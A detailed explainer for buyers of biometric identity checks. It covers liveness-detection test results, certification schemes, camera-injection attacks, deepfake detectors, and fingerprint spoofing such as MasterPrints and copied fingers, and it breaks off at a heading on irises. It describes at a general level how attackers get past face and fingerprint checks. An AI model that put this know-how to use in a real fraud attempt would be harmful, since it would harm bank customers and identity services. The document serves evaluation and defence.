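A system that blocks expensive attacks can still miss simpler ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from Aware, a US biometrics company, blocked every class C attack but failed to meet the overall attack threshold, so it must have let through too many of the simpler attacks. Aware's active system blocked every class A and B attack but evidently fell short on class C, since Idemia's was the only active system to meet all the thresholds. A vendor that advertises protection against Hollywood-grade masks should therefore also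 show its results for paper attacks.

DHS published the results under code names, and companies chose whether to identify themselves. Those that did mostly had good results. A buyer whose vendor took part can ask the vendor for its code name and look up the score.

### The previous round

DHS had run a similar test before, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), with six active and fifteen passive systems. Paravision and others publicised their results in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, two active and two passive systems stopped all the attacks, and the median system missed only 2% of printouts and screens. The system that missed 88% of them was in this earlier test. Missing that many of the cheapest attacks amounts to having no liveness detection, yet DHS considered the systems it had chosen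 broadly representative of the state of the art.

DHS tested each active system on iPhones and Android phones, which gave twelve combinations, and set a limit of 3% for missed attacks. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that ten of the twelve met the limit for class A attacks, but only six did for class B and six for class C, which are more demanding.

The active systems were much worse at accepting genuine users. They rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of them, and none met the 3% limit that DHS had also set for this error. Their error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over, so a pension provider would probably see worse results than the average suggests. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users, though it was again tested on pictures taken in advance.

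Both rounds show that products differed far more from one another than active methods did from passive ones, so a buyer gains more from seeing a product's own results than from choosing a category. The rounds don't show that passive systems got worse. Two of them stopped every attack in the first round and none did in the second, but the entrants changed, and the attacks may have too. The numbers of passes aren't comparable either, because the limit for rejected users rose from 3% to 5%.

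### Dim rooms and different phones

A passive system's low rejection rate can depend heavily on good pictures. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, a workshop paper from the same DHS programme. They tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies from 634 volunteers, using the same three phone models as the rally. In the first condition, staff helped volunteers take a picture in good office light. In the second, staff helped again, but the light was between 0 and 20 lux, which ranges from darkness to a very dim room. In the third, the light was good, but volunteers followed on-screen instructions without help and an app took the picture automatically, much as a bank's app would.

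The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers took each system's worst rate across the three phones and counted how many stayed below 3%:

| Condition | Systems below 3% | Typical system's rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture, no staff | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that separates the effect of the conditions from the effects of the system and the phone. The model uses the odds of rejection, which are the number of rejections divided by the number of acceptances. Low light multiplied these odds by about four, and automatic capture roughly doubled them. The light during automatic capture was also warmer and came more directly from the front, which may explain part of that increase.

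Some systems failed far more often with certain phones and lighting than the averages suggest. One rejected nobody in office light on any phone, but in low light it rejected 4% of users on the Samsung, 38% on the Pixel and 66% on the iPhone. Another rejected 44% of users on the Samsung even in office light. In the model, the phone accounts for almost as much of the variation as the vendor does, and the test covered only three of the thousands of types of phone that customers own.

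Howard and colleagues describe how these rejections can weaken security, though they did not measure attacks. Genuine customers vastly outnumber attackers, so when a system rejects too many people at night, the operator comes under pressure to loosen its threshold. The looser threshold also applies in daylight and lets more attacks through. A buyer should therefore get both error rates at the threshold that will be in use, with the rejection rate measured on customers using their own phones alone.

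### What NIST found in 2023

The largest public comparison of passive software is older. In early 2023, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST, on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. The products have changed since, but the way they failed is still instructive. Six of the tests involved impersonation with still pictures, and the table gives the best result that any algorithm achieved in each:

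| Type of attack | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine pictures are rejected | Genuine pictures rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with hands and frame out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

NIST named an attack type only if several developers could already detect it. It did not disclose which others it used, so that vendors would not tune their software to them. All of them were publicly documented, so developers could have prepared, but the best algorithm against type 4 would have had to reject a fifth of genuine pictures to catch 99% of those attacks.

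Even these figures are optimistic for a buyer, who gets one algorithm rather than the best of 82 for each attack. No algorithm led in every row. When the researchers added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation test. Combining independent products is expensive, but it is one of the few improvements here supported by direct evidence. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a single picture.

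### What a certificate covers

Most buyers will never see a test as thorough as these and will have to rely on a certificate. The usual reference is ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing and reporting liveness detection. It defines APCER, BPCER and a third measure, IAPAR, which is the share of impersonation attempts that get past both liveness detection and matching. Under the standard, laboratories also sort attack objects into *species*, each made by the same method from different people's faces. The standard sets no pass mark, so "ISO 30107-3 compliant" describes how a laboratory measured a product, not how well the product performed. The "Level 1" to "Level 3" results that vendors often quote come from iBeta, a testing company. Identy.io equates Levels 1 and 2 with the rally's classes A and B.

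The FIDO Alliance sets pass marks in its certification for remote identity checks. A laboratory recruits 15 people and makes 14 species of attack object for each, six at the easier Level A and eight at Level B. It presents each object ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in all. To pass, a product must let through no more than 7% of the attempts with any one species (at most 10 of the 150) and less than 4% of all attempts. Without the 4% limit, a product could let through 6% of all attempts and still pass.

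FIDO's separate programme for login devices is more lenient at its lower levels, where it allows 15% per species. A buyer should therefore ask which programme and level a certificate belongs to.

Both levels include the deepfake videos that FIDO added in 2023, but passing does not necessarily mean that the software can recognize a deepfake. The laboratory plays the videos on a screen in front of the camera, so the software can reject them by detecting the screen, however convincing the face is. The next section covers injected videos, which give the software no screen to detect.

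The certification has three other limits. It concentrates on attacks that need minimal expertise, so it leaves out most of the rally's class C attacks. The laboratory must give the vendor its recipes and materials well before the test, although it must also tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology. The laboratory also doesn't have to test conditions that only cause more false rejections, so a certified product may work badly in the dim rooms that Howard and colleagues tested.

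For login systems, NIST recommends but does not require a 7% limit on IAPAR, which it suggests testing under the ISO standard. Repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success well above 7%. NIST allows ten failed attempts in a row before it requires a delay, if the system has liveness detection that meets its requirements. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. The real chance is probably lower, because a mask that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Under NIST's rules, the attacker would also need the customer's phone or other physical device. A service that checks faces without that second factor should not treat 7% as good enough. With FIDO's limit of five tries for remote checks, the same calculation gives 30%, which is still high for opening a bank account.

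### How much a score of zero proves

Vendors often report that no attack succeeded in testing, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many attacks the laboratory tried. If a system misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it stops all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that misses 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of stopping 300 attempts in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. After 300 attempts without a success, a tester can therefore rule out miss rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a miss rate of 0.9%.

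For other numbers of attempts, the tester looks for the *p* at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

| Attempts, none successful | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
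|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Real tests often use few samples. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) mentions a test under the ISO standard that used 150 fake and 50 genuine samples from six people. With no errors, a test of that size would support a claim that the system misses less than 2% of attacks and rejects less than 6% of customers. In NIST's test, the best algorithm missed none of the 207 pictures of silicone masks, which supports a claim of "below 1.4%". Identy.io's announcement reports 0% without giving the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the true rate might be 0.2% or 2%. The bound also depends on the confidence level. FIDO uses 80% for some of its other error rates, which replaces the 3 in the calculation with 1.61 and nearly halves the bound without any extra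 testing.

The rule of three also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts with the same object are not. FIDO's 150 attempts per species come from 15 objects shown ten times each. If repeated attempts behaved like new ones, a test in which no attack succeeded would support a success rate below 2%. If each object either always worked or never did, the test would amount to only 15 trials, and the bound would be about 18% (the rule of three gives 20%, which is slightly too high for so few trials). The right bound lies between these figures, so the number of different masks and people matters more than the number of presentations.

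Pooling results across species can mislead in a similar way. Zero successes in all 2,100 of FIDO's attempts would give an upper bound of 0.14% on the success rate, but only for an attacker who picks one of the 14 species at random. For any one species, the bound is still 2% at best. Barely passing is even weaker evidence. Ten successes in 150 attempts is a rate of 6.7%, which is within the limit but compatible with a true rate of about 11%. A product with a true miss rate of 7% for one species would pass the test for that species about half the time. FIDO therefore expects vendors to aim well below the limit.

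### Attacks that the laboratory did not try

The remaining problem is that the rule of three covers only the kinds of attack in the test, however many attempts it includes. Unlike the hazards in an ordinary safety test, an attacker can study the product and keep looking until something works. NIST's results give an idea of how much the miss rate can vary between kinds of attack. The best software missed none of the ordinary photographs and screens but missed 13% of attack type 4, which was already public knowledge. Few people would have thought to put printed T-shirts, which researchers tested in 2022, on a laboratory's original list of attacks.

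Liveness software does not have to recognise every new face generator, because an attacker who puts a generated face in front of a camera still has to display it somehow. If the software detects screens reliably, a better deepfake on the same screen helps the attacker little. Progress in AI therefore threatens passive liveness detection less than it threatens the spoofed-speech detectors in call centres, which have to judge the generated sound itself. This argument fails when the display changes, for example to a new kind of screen or a better mask, and it does not apply when the attacker bypasses the camera.

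Incode's results show how hard it is to generalise from one test to another. Its passive system missed the rally's attack threshold, but within about three months the company had a perfect score in iBeta's Level 3 test, which uses hyper-realistic masks. Incode attributes the improvement to retraining, and that may well be right. But the two laboratories used different attacks, so the perfect score doesn't show that the new version would have passed the rally. Results can also go out of date quickly. If a vendor can retrain its model in a few months, a bank may be running a version that no laboratory has tested, which could be better or worse than the tested one.

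Before signing, a buyer can ask for the result for the worst attack type in each class, the number of different objects and people used to produce each figure, and the result for at least one attack type that the vendor's engineers did not know about in advance. The contract can then require the vendor to repeat the test, with some new attacks each time, after every change to the model or its threshold. Vendors may resist including new attacks because that makes a perfect score hard to keep. But an error rate that rises from 0% to 3% when the laboratory adds a new mask is more useful to the buyer than repeated 0% results against the old masks.

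## Checking that the image came from a real camera

Liveness detection analyzes whatever image it receives. If an attacker replaces the camera's output with a good video of the customer, the video has no paper grain, screen pixels or mask edges to detect. Software that stopped every mask and screen replay in laboratory tests may therefore accept it.

NIST says liveness detection offers some protection, because a forged video has to fool it as well as reach the server, but considers it "not sufficient to address all possible cases". Injection is also easier to repeat. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics warn in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* that an attacker who has found a way to inject one video can inject thousands, whereas someone has to hold up each mask by hand.

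Nobody has a reliable count of these attacks. A market report by Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence forecasts 122 million attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028. The article on the European experts cites the same report as forecasting 4 billion attacks by 2028, but Biometric Update's summary gives 4 billion as the yearly number of checks for injection, most of which would be on honest customers.

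### Where an attacker can replace the picture

A picture passes from the camera through a phone or computer's software to an app or web page, and then to the service's server. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, describes two general ways to replace the picture. An attacker can get the app to accept a false camera as real, or leave the real camera running and swap its picture for another on the way to the recognition software. Both require some control over the device, which a remote fraudster usually has because he is using his own.

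Besides deepfakes, the draft lists unaltered recordings that an attacker could inject, such as one from a customer's earlier session. Every frame of such a recording is genuine, so it has no signs of forgery for a deepfake detector to find. An attacker who prepares a deepfake in advance has time to remove its flaws but can't adapt it to anything unexpected during the check. A live deepfake allows this but usually has more flaws. The draft therefore recommends combining defences that block injection with defences that examine the video.

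### Defences and what they assume

A service can require attestation, a signed statement that the phone is unmodified, before trusting its picture. The statement can also show that nobody has altered the app. This defence assumes that the signing key is safe inside the phone and that attestation catches every change that would let someone replace the picture. Attestation doesn't cover the scene in front of the lens, so the service still needs liveness detection to catch an attacker who points an unmodified phone at a screen.

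A more direct solution would be a camera that signs each picture in its own hardware, so that software could not later replace the picture unnoticed. The European experts consider this technically possible. They don't expect it to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras lack this protection and because they expect market demand, rather than regulation, to drive adoption. Most services instead encrypt the connection between the app and the server. This stops tampering in transit, but it doesn't help if an attacker replaced the picture before it was encrypted.

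The server can also send an unpredictable signal and look for its effect in the video. If it asks for one of *N* equally likely sequences of head movements, and an attacker has prepared videos for *k* of them, his chance of having the right one is *k*/*N*. With one video, his chance per attempt is 50% if there are two possible sequences and 1% if there are 100. The ISO/IEC draft suggests more than a hundred sequences. It requires the server to choose the sequence and protect it on the way to the device, because an attacker who controls the app could otherwise read the sequence in advance or pick one that suits him.

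This calculation applies only to prepared videos, since a live face swap can turn left or right on request. Responses to instructions sent to the device are harder to fake. The server may tell the camera to change focus or the screen to flash certain colours, and the generator then has to reproduce the right blur or reflection at the right moment. This approach assumes that generators aren't fast and accurate enough to do so in real time. Random requests are worthwhile even if a live deepfake can obey them, because they force the attacker to use live deepfakes, whose flaws are easier to detect than those of polished, prepared videos.

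### Phone app or web browser

The ISO/IEC draft notes that attackers can use many kinds of software to imitate a camera on a computer. Doing the same on a phone is possible but usually takes a modified phone and expert knowledge of mobile apps. A service can also check more through an app than through a website. An app can obtain raw images before the phone processes them, read the motion sensor to see whether the phone moved when the picture did, and, on current phones, request attestation, which is evidence that the app and phone are unmodified. A website has less control over the camera and generally can't verify that the browser and the software behind it are unmodified.

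Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) tested a check that a website can still make in *Virtual camera detection*. They work for Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan that develops remote identity checks. Their web application asks the camera to change its settings and records how it responds, because software imitating a camera tends to respond differently from hardware. The detection model doesn't examine the face. The researchers collected 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, trained the model on part of the data and tested it on the rest.

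The model achieved an AUC (area under the curve) above 0.9. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking only the camera's name would have worked much less well, because in 2,078 of the attacks the name was missing or did not identify the software behind the camera.

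However, the AUC probably overstates how well the method works. Attacks made up 35% of the Windows sessions but only 4% of the Android sessions, so guessing from the operating system alone would give an AUC of about 0.75 on this collection. Cameras respond differently on different operating systems, so the model may partly have learned to recognise Windows computers, even though the operating system was not among its listed inputs. The method also detects only false cameras, so it would miss a picture that an attacker replaced after a real camera took it.

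A bank that accepts selfies through both an app and a website is roughly as secure as the website, because a fraudster can choose the weaker route. Some customers have no suitable phone, so requiring the app may be unacceptable. The bank could instead require an extra check, such as a branch visit, from people who use the website.

### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar fakes

Forensic analysis looks for traces of forgery in the picture, such as blur around the mouth. It requires nothing from the device except the picture, so it works equally well with an app and a website. It depends on new fakes resembling the fakes in the detector's training data, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

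According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that people shared on social media during 2024, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a nearly perfect detector that loses half its AUC does about as well as chance. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the apparent progress on standard tests to shortcuts, where detectors learn incidental features of a collection instead of signs of forgery.

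Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*. They adjusted only 0.03% of the parameters of a large pre-trained image network and tested the resulting detector on 14 academic deepfake collections from 2019 to 2025. It performed well across them, and the newer collections were not consistently harder than the older ones. Training on real and fake versions of the same source video was essential, because it leaves the detector fewer irrelevant differences to learn. However, earlier detectors have also done well on academic collections and then failed on fakes from the internet.

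A more recent comparison, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), tested 36 detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult. Five were commercial services, seven were general AI models that can interpret images, and 24 were open source. The commercial services had the best median result, followed by the general models, though a few open-source detectors matched or beat the best general models at ranking fakes above real images.

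Of the 100 images, 79 were fake, so a program that labelled every image fake would be 79% accurate without being able to tell real images from fake ones. The researchers therefore ranked the detectors by a correlation measure on which that program scores zero. Some detectors ranked the images well but classified them poorly at the threshold their makers had set, a problem that also affected the spoofed-speech detectors in ASVspoof 5. With only 21 real images, a single false alarm changes the false alarm rate by almost five percentage points, so small differences between products mean little.

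Neither the social media clips nor these 100 images are selfies from identity checks. A selfie shows one face, from the front and close up, which probably makes detection easier. The bank also has a picture of the person the applicant claims to be, which a social media platform lacks. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) presents a detector for bank checks that uses this picture and changes in the face's embedding during the video. According to the paper, such detectors still have difficulty recognising both face swaps and animated photographs, and working when blur, noise or compression degrades the picture. An attacker can degrade a picture on purpose. In a benchmark by Sumsub, an identity verification company, simple reductions in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

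A buyer can ask a vendor how well its detector catches fakes from generators that were not in its training data. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025) is a useful model for this because it tests detectors separately on new people, a new generator, and both at once. A vendor that reports only the first result has shown that its detector can catch fakes of new people made with generators it was trained on, but a fraudster can use a newer generator.

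### The Hong Kong sandbox

In October 2025 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's bank regulator, announced the second group of banks in its generative AI sandbox, where they can test new systems under its guidance. The Hong Kong Government said several participants would use AI to simulate attacks on their own defences against deepfake fraud. A year later, Ping An Digital Bank said in a press release that its system for checking customers' selfies had shown "a detection accuracy of over 96%" (LiveNews.co.nz, *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort*, 2026).

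The bank reported this figure itself. The press release doesn't give the number of selfies, the share that were fake, the generators that produced the fakes or the false alarm rate. HSBC called its deepfake detection trial in the same sandbox successful, but the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported no figures for it in *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例*.

The missing false alarm rate matters because fakes are rare. Ping An's technology supplier, OneConnect, says its platform has handled more than 90 million requests in mainland China and blocked more than 20,000 attacks, according to a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 千龙网, *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试，以“AI对抗AI”提升反深度伪造能力*. That is about one blocked attack in 4,500 requests. If fakes were that rare, a detector that misjudged 4% of genuine selfies and 4% of fake ones would raise nearly 190 false alarms for every fake it caught. The true proportion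 of fakes is unknown because a count of blocked attacks leaves out the successful ones.

OneConnect also advertises a detection rate above 99% for the platform but doesn't explain how it measured this. The figure from the sandbox was lower, which is a reason to ask how OneConnect got the higher one.

### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

CEN/TS 18099 is a specification for testing products against injection. A laboratory tries to inject false faces or other biometric data into a product and measures how often the product rejects genuine users. The specification does not cover presentation attacks, which are the subject of ISO/IEC 30107. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved the specification in October 2024 for an initial three years. After two years, CEN's members will consider whether to turn it into a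 full European standard.

The ISO/IEC draft builds on this specification and sets out three levels, though the details may differ from the European version and could still change:

| Level | Kinds of injected media | Ways of injecting them | Working time | Successful attacks that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none, a declaration is enough | none | self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a test centre | rated basic or lower |
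| Substantial | at least 10 | at least 2 | 25 days | rated substantial or lower |
| High | at least 15 | at least 3 | at least 30 days | rated high or lower |

Laboratories rate each attack by adding points for the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it needs, how hard it is to get access to the product and to the victim's biometric data, and how closely anyone supervises the session. They assign points once for developing the attack and again for repeating it. A total of 10 to 19 is basic, 20 to 29 enhanced basic, 30 to 39 substantial, and 40 or more high. For example, if an expert needs five days to develop an attack and half a day to repeat it, time adds 3 points for development and 3 for repetition, and expertise adds 5 and 4. If the attack scores nothing on the other criteria, its total is 15, which is basic.

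A product can pass at the substantial level even if the laboratory broke into it with an attack rated high, because attacks rated above the level of the test don't count against it. iBeta, which began offering tests under the European specification in 2026, notes in a sponsored Biometric Update post, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), that an attack's rating can fall as technology makes the attack easier. An attack that was too difficult to count when a product passed may therefore count a year later.

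The result is a pass or a fail, with no measured rate of missed attacks equivalent to APCER. The laboratory looks for a successful attack that it can repeat, so a pass does not mean that the product misses fewer than, say, 1% of attacks. A pass also does not guarantee that the product is convenient for genuine users. The draft's example of a failing rejection rate for these users is 15%, three times the limit in the latest US government rally.

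A product may pass without showing that it can recognise a deepfake. Under the draft, a laboratory that can't get any picture into the product within the allotted time doesn't have to make the fake videos. iBeta likewise counts an attack as stopped whichever part of the system stops it. This is sensible for judging a complete system, but the result depends on the whole installation. If a bank buys a product that passed as a phone app and uses the same face analysis on its website, the part that blocked the attacks may be missing. One vendor, Identomat, has a certificate that covers only its software for iPhones and other iOS devices.

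The specification also doesn't cover the implementation of secure elements (protected chips that hold keys) or other cryptography. A pass therefore doesn't confirm that the keys behind an attestation are safe, so the bank needs separate evidence of that.

The names of the levels can confuse buyers. iBeta calls the high level Level 3, but Ingenium, another laboratory, certified the vendor iProov at "Level 2 (High)", according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*. The word "high" is therefore a better guide than the number. iProov also claimed in November 2025 to be the only vendor with independent confirmation that it met NIST's new biometric requirements, but a product's certificate can't cover the rules that NIST sets for the organisation using it.

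ISO/IEC's project page for the international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, listed it as a working draft in June 2026, after a round of comments had closed. iBeta expects publication in 2027. The drafters are discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would have to try, which would make certificates easier to compare. A separate ISO/IEC project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is to cover testing deepfake detectors and reporting the results. ETSI 119 461, a European standard for identity proofing, already requires services to test their injection defences and document the evidence.

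### What NIST requires and what it only recommends

NIST's guidelines of 2025 set these rules for remote identity proofing:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Technical checks that the sensor is genuine, such as detecting false cameras, simulated phones or phones with their protections removed | Required |
| Analysis of all submitted images and video for signs of forgery | Required |
| Tests of automated analysis on forged and genuine media, with documented miss rates | Required |
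| Protected connections for all data | Required |
| Attestation of the device or authentication of the sensor | Recommended |
| Passive detection of forged media in every type of session | Recommended |
| A search for traces of known AI generators | Recommended |
| Human review to catch the software's errors | Recommended |

A capable attacker can try to evade most of the technical checks that NIST requires. NIST only recommends attestation, which is harder to fake. It probably had little choice, since requiring attestation could exclude people who apply through a web browser. For logins, NIST also only recommends checking the sensor and the device. That is easier to justify, because a remote attacker would still lack the customer's physical authenticator.

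When staff speak to applicants by video call, the organisation must also train them to look for delays, sound that doesn't match the lips and uneven skin tone. Staff must make random requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between the camera and their face, which makes flaws in a live deepfake more likely to show. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* suggests, but does not require, combining active and passive liveness detection against injected video.

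The guidelines set no maximum miss rate for forged media, but software that checks identity documents may accept no more than 10% of fraudulent ones. A provider with a poor deepfake detector could therefore satisfy the rule on analysing media if it tests the detector and records the results. But NIST also requires the provider to give those results, including the kinds of fakes in the test, to any organisation that relies on its checks and asks for them. A bank that buys identity checks from a provider following these rules should request the test results.

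The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, has written assessment criteria for the latest version, Revision 4. It published the identity proofing criteria in March 2026 and the authentication criteria by July, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Revision 3 certificates remain valid, and their holders can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch to Revision 4. Because the injection requirements are new in Revision 4, a service can hold a valid Kantara certificate in late 2026 even if no assessor has checked its defences against injection.

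## Fingerprints, irises and behaviour as alternatives

A bank that no longer trusts faces and voices could check another trait instead. This might help for two reasons, which people often confuse. The trait may rarely be recorded, so an impostor has nothing to copy, or the sensor may be hard to deceive even with a good copy.

A single leak permanently removes the first advantage, because a customer can't change her veins any more than her face. She and her bank may never find out about the leak. *Hierarchical Perceptual Noise Injection for Social Media Fingerprint Privacy Protection* (2022) cites a 2019 Forbes report of a breach that exposed millions of fingerprint and face records. A customer can enrol another finger, but she has only ten, and one breach may expose them all.

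The second advantage comes from the device, and it remains even after a leak. Laboratories can measure it and manufacturers can improve it, but a good result for one scanner doesn't apply to another.

| Trait | Everyday exposure | What an impostor has to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Touched surfaces, sharp photos of fingertips | A contact scanner, or a phone camera in some checks |
| Iris | Sharp close-ups of the eye | Usually a near-infrared camera |
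| Finger veins | Almost none, because they lie under the skin | A near-infrared scanner |
| Typing and phone handling | Apps and websites that log timing or motion | Software that reads the keyboard, touchscreen and motion sensors |
| Gait | Any video of the person walking | A camera or a phone's motion sensors |

### Fingertips in photographs

In August 2026 the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, warned that good phone cameras and AI make it easier to recover fingerprints from public photos, such as those of people making a peace sign. *Peace-Zeichen im Selfie* (Hesse, 2026) reports the agency's warning that the more high-resolution pictures are public, the more completely someone could reconstruct the pattern. NDTV's *Think Twice Before Flashing Peace Sign In Pics* reports that earlier that year the security expert Li Chang showed on Chinese television how much fingerprint detail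 a celebrity's selfie contained.

In *Fingerabdrücke aus Selfies*, the fact-checker Wannenmacher (2026) rates the danger of fingerprints being copied from selfies as real under certain conditions. The best evidence is a Japanese paper from 2018, in which researchers photographed fingers with two SLR cameras and a smartphone and made replicas that matching software accepted as the real fingers. In a demonstration a year earlier, the photographer stood three metres away but used an SLR with a long lens. In a group photo the fingertips are usually too small, and uploading a picture often removes more detail. AI sharpening can also add ridges that the finger doesn't have, so a crisp print may still be wrong. Wannenmacher found no evidence of widespread fraud using ordinary selfies.

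Even with a good print, the thief needs a replica that the phone's sensor accepts. He also needs the phone itself, as he would to get past its face check.

### Synthetic fingerprints that match many people

AI models can generate fingerprints in large numbers. *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation* (2025) presents a model that produces several impressions of the same finger, as well as images of fake fingers. Researchers use such images to train and test their own systems. The models mostly generate prints of fingers that don't exist, whereas a voice clone copies a chosen person. An impostor who wants to copy a particular finger still needs a picture of it. Even a made-up finger doesn't always stay consistent from one impression to the next. *Intra-finger Variability of Diffusion-based Latent Fingerprint Generation* (2026) warns that generation can shift ridges and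 minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, and so corrupt the finger's identity.

Someone with a stolen phone might instead try a fingerprint that resembles many people's. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017) showed that such prints exist. Small phone sensors see only part of a finger, so a phone stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them. The researchers trained a neural network to generate fingerprint images, then searched for one that a commercial matcher accepted for as many people as possible. They used half of a collection of 720 people, with 12 partial prints each, for the search and tested the resulting print on the other half.

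Charity, Memon and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints*, later built sets of up to ten prints, in which each new print was meant to match people whom the earlier ones had missed. They used the same collection and a newer version of the matcher. The table shows the share of people in the test half whom the prints matched:

| Prints tried | FMR of 0.1% | FMR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
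| One optimised print | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| Up to ten optimised prints | 33% to 41% | 2.4% to 2.5% |
| Ten random synthetic prints | 6.8% | 0.1% |

The number of people a single print can match depends heavily on the threshold. At a false match rate of 0.1%, which Bontrager and colleagues considered realistic for phones, one print matched 81 of 360 people. At 0.01%, NIST's current limit, it matched four.

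Part of the weakness comes from storing 12 partial prints. If each comparison has an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, a stranger's finger has a 1 − 0.999¹² = 1.2% chance of matching at least one of them. The optimised print matched about 19 times as often as that, but even the stranger's chance is 12 times the quoted FMR. A buyer should therefore ask whether a fingerprint product's error rate is per comparison or per attempt.

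These results also overstate how well the attack would work in practice. Both teams compared image files and did not test a physical fake finger on a sensor. The optimised prints mostly did worse on matchers that the researchers had not used in the search. At an FMR of 0.1%, the print made for phone sensors matched only 2.8% and 3.6% of people on two other matchers, although a print modelled on inked fingerprint cards matched 23% on the older of the two. Phones also limit attempts, often to five. *PrintListener* (2024) therefore uses sets of five prints, and draws on information about the fingerprint in the sound of a finger rubbing a surface.

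### Copied fingers on a scanner

NIST makes liveness detection optional for fingerprints, but public tests suggest that buyers should require it and then check how well it works on their own scanner.

LivDet is a series of competitions in fingerprint liveness detection. *LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) reports how 17 algorithms performed on images from four scanners. Entrants had real and fake training samples for two of the scanners. For the other two, they had only real samples and didn't know the make. On average, the algorithms missed 14.9% of the fakes on the known scanners and 39.6% on the unknown ones. The fakes also differed between the two groups. All those for the unknown scanners were made from traces that a finger had left on a phone screen, which tend to be harder to detect, while half of those for the known scanners were made with the person's cooperation.

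The winning algorithm missed 7.2% of the fakes made with people's cooperation on one known scanner and 0.06% on the other. Two of the three materials used for the fakes were the same for both scanners, so much of this hundredfold difference probably comes from the hardware.

*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reported no better results. Three systems entered the test that used contact scanners. The entry from UNIFESP, a Brazilian university, had an IAPAR of only 0.22%, meaning that about one fake in 450 passed both liveness detection and matching. But it rejected 99.7% of genuine comparisons. The entry from the company JIIOV Technology was the most usable, with an IAPAR of 16.5%, more than twice NIST's recommended limit. The entry from Dermalog, a German biometrics company, missed 96.2% of the fakes. A badly set threshold may be to blame, because the same entry classified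 about 85% of images correctly in another part of the competition, which would be impossible with that miss rate.

None of the contact scanners in these competitions was a phone's built-in sensor, and the algorithms used only the images, not other measurements a sensor might make. The percentages therefore don't describe current phones, but they show that a fingerprint scanner is not automatically harder to fool than a camera.

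Some services photograph the finger with the phone's ordinary camera. This gives up the special sensor, which was the main advantage over face recognition. Dermalog submitted the only such system to a 2025 test. It classified at least 95% of images correctly on iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, but only 56% on a Huawei phone. Its training data included images from other phones in the test, but not from the Huawei.

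### Irises that people recognise less well than software

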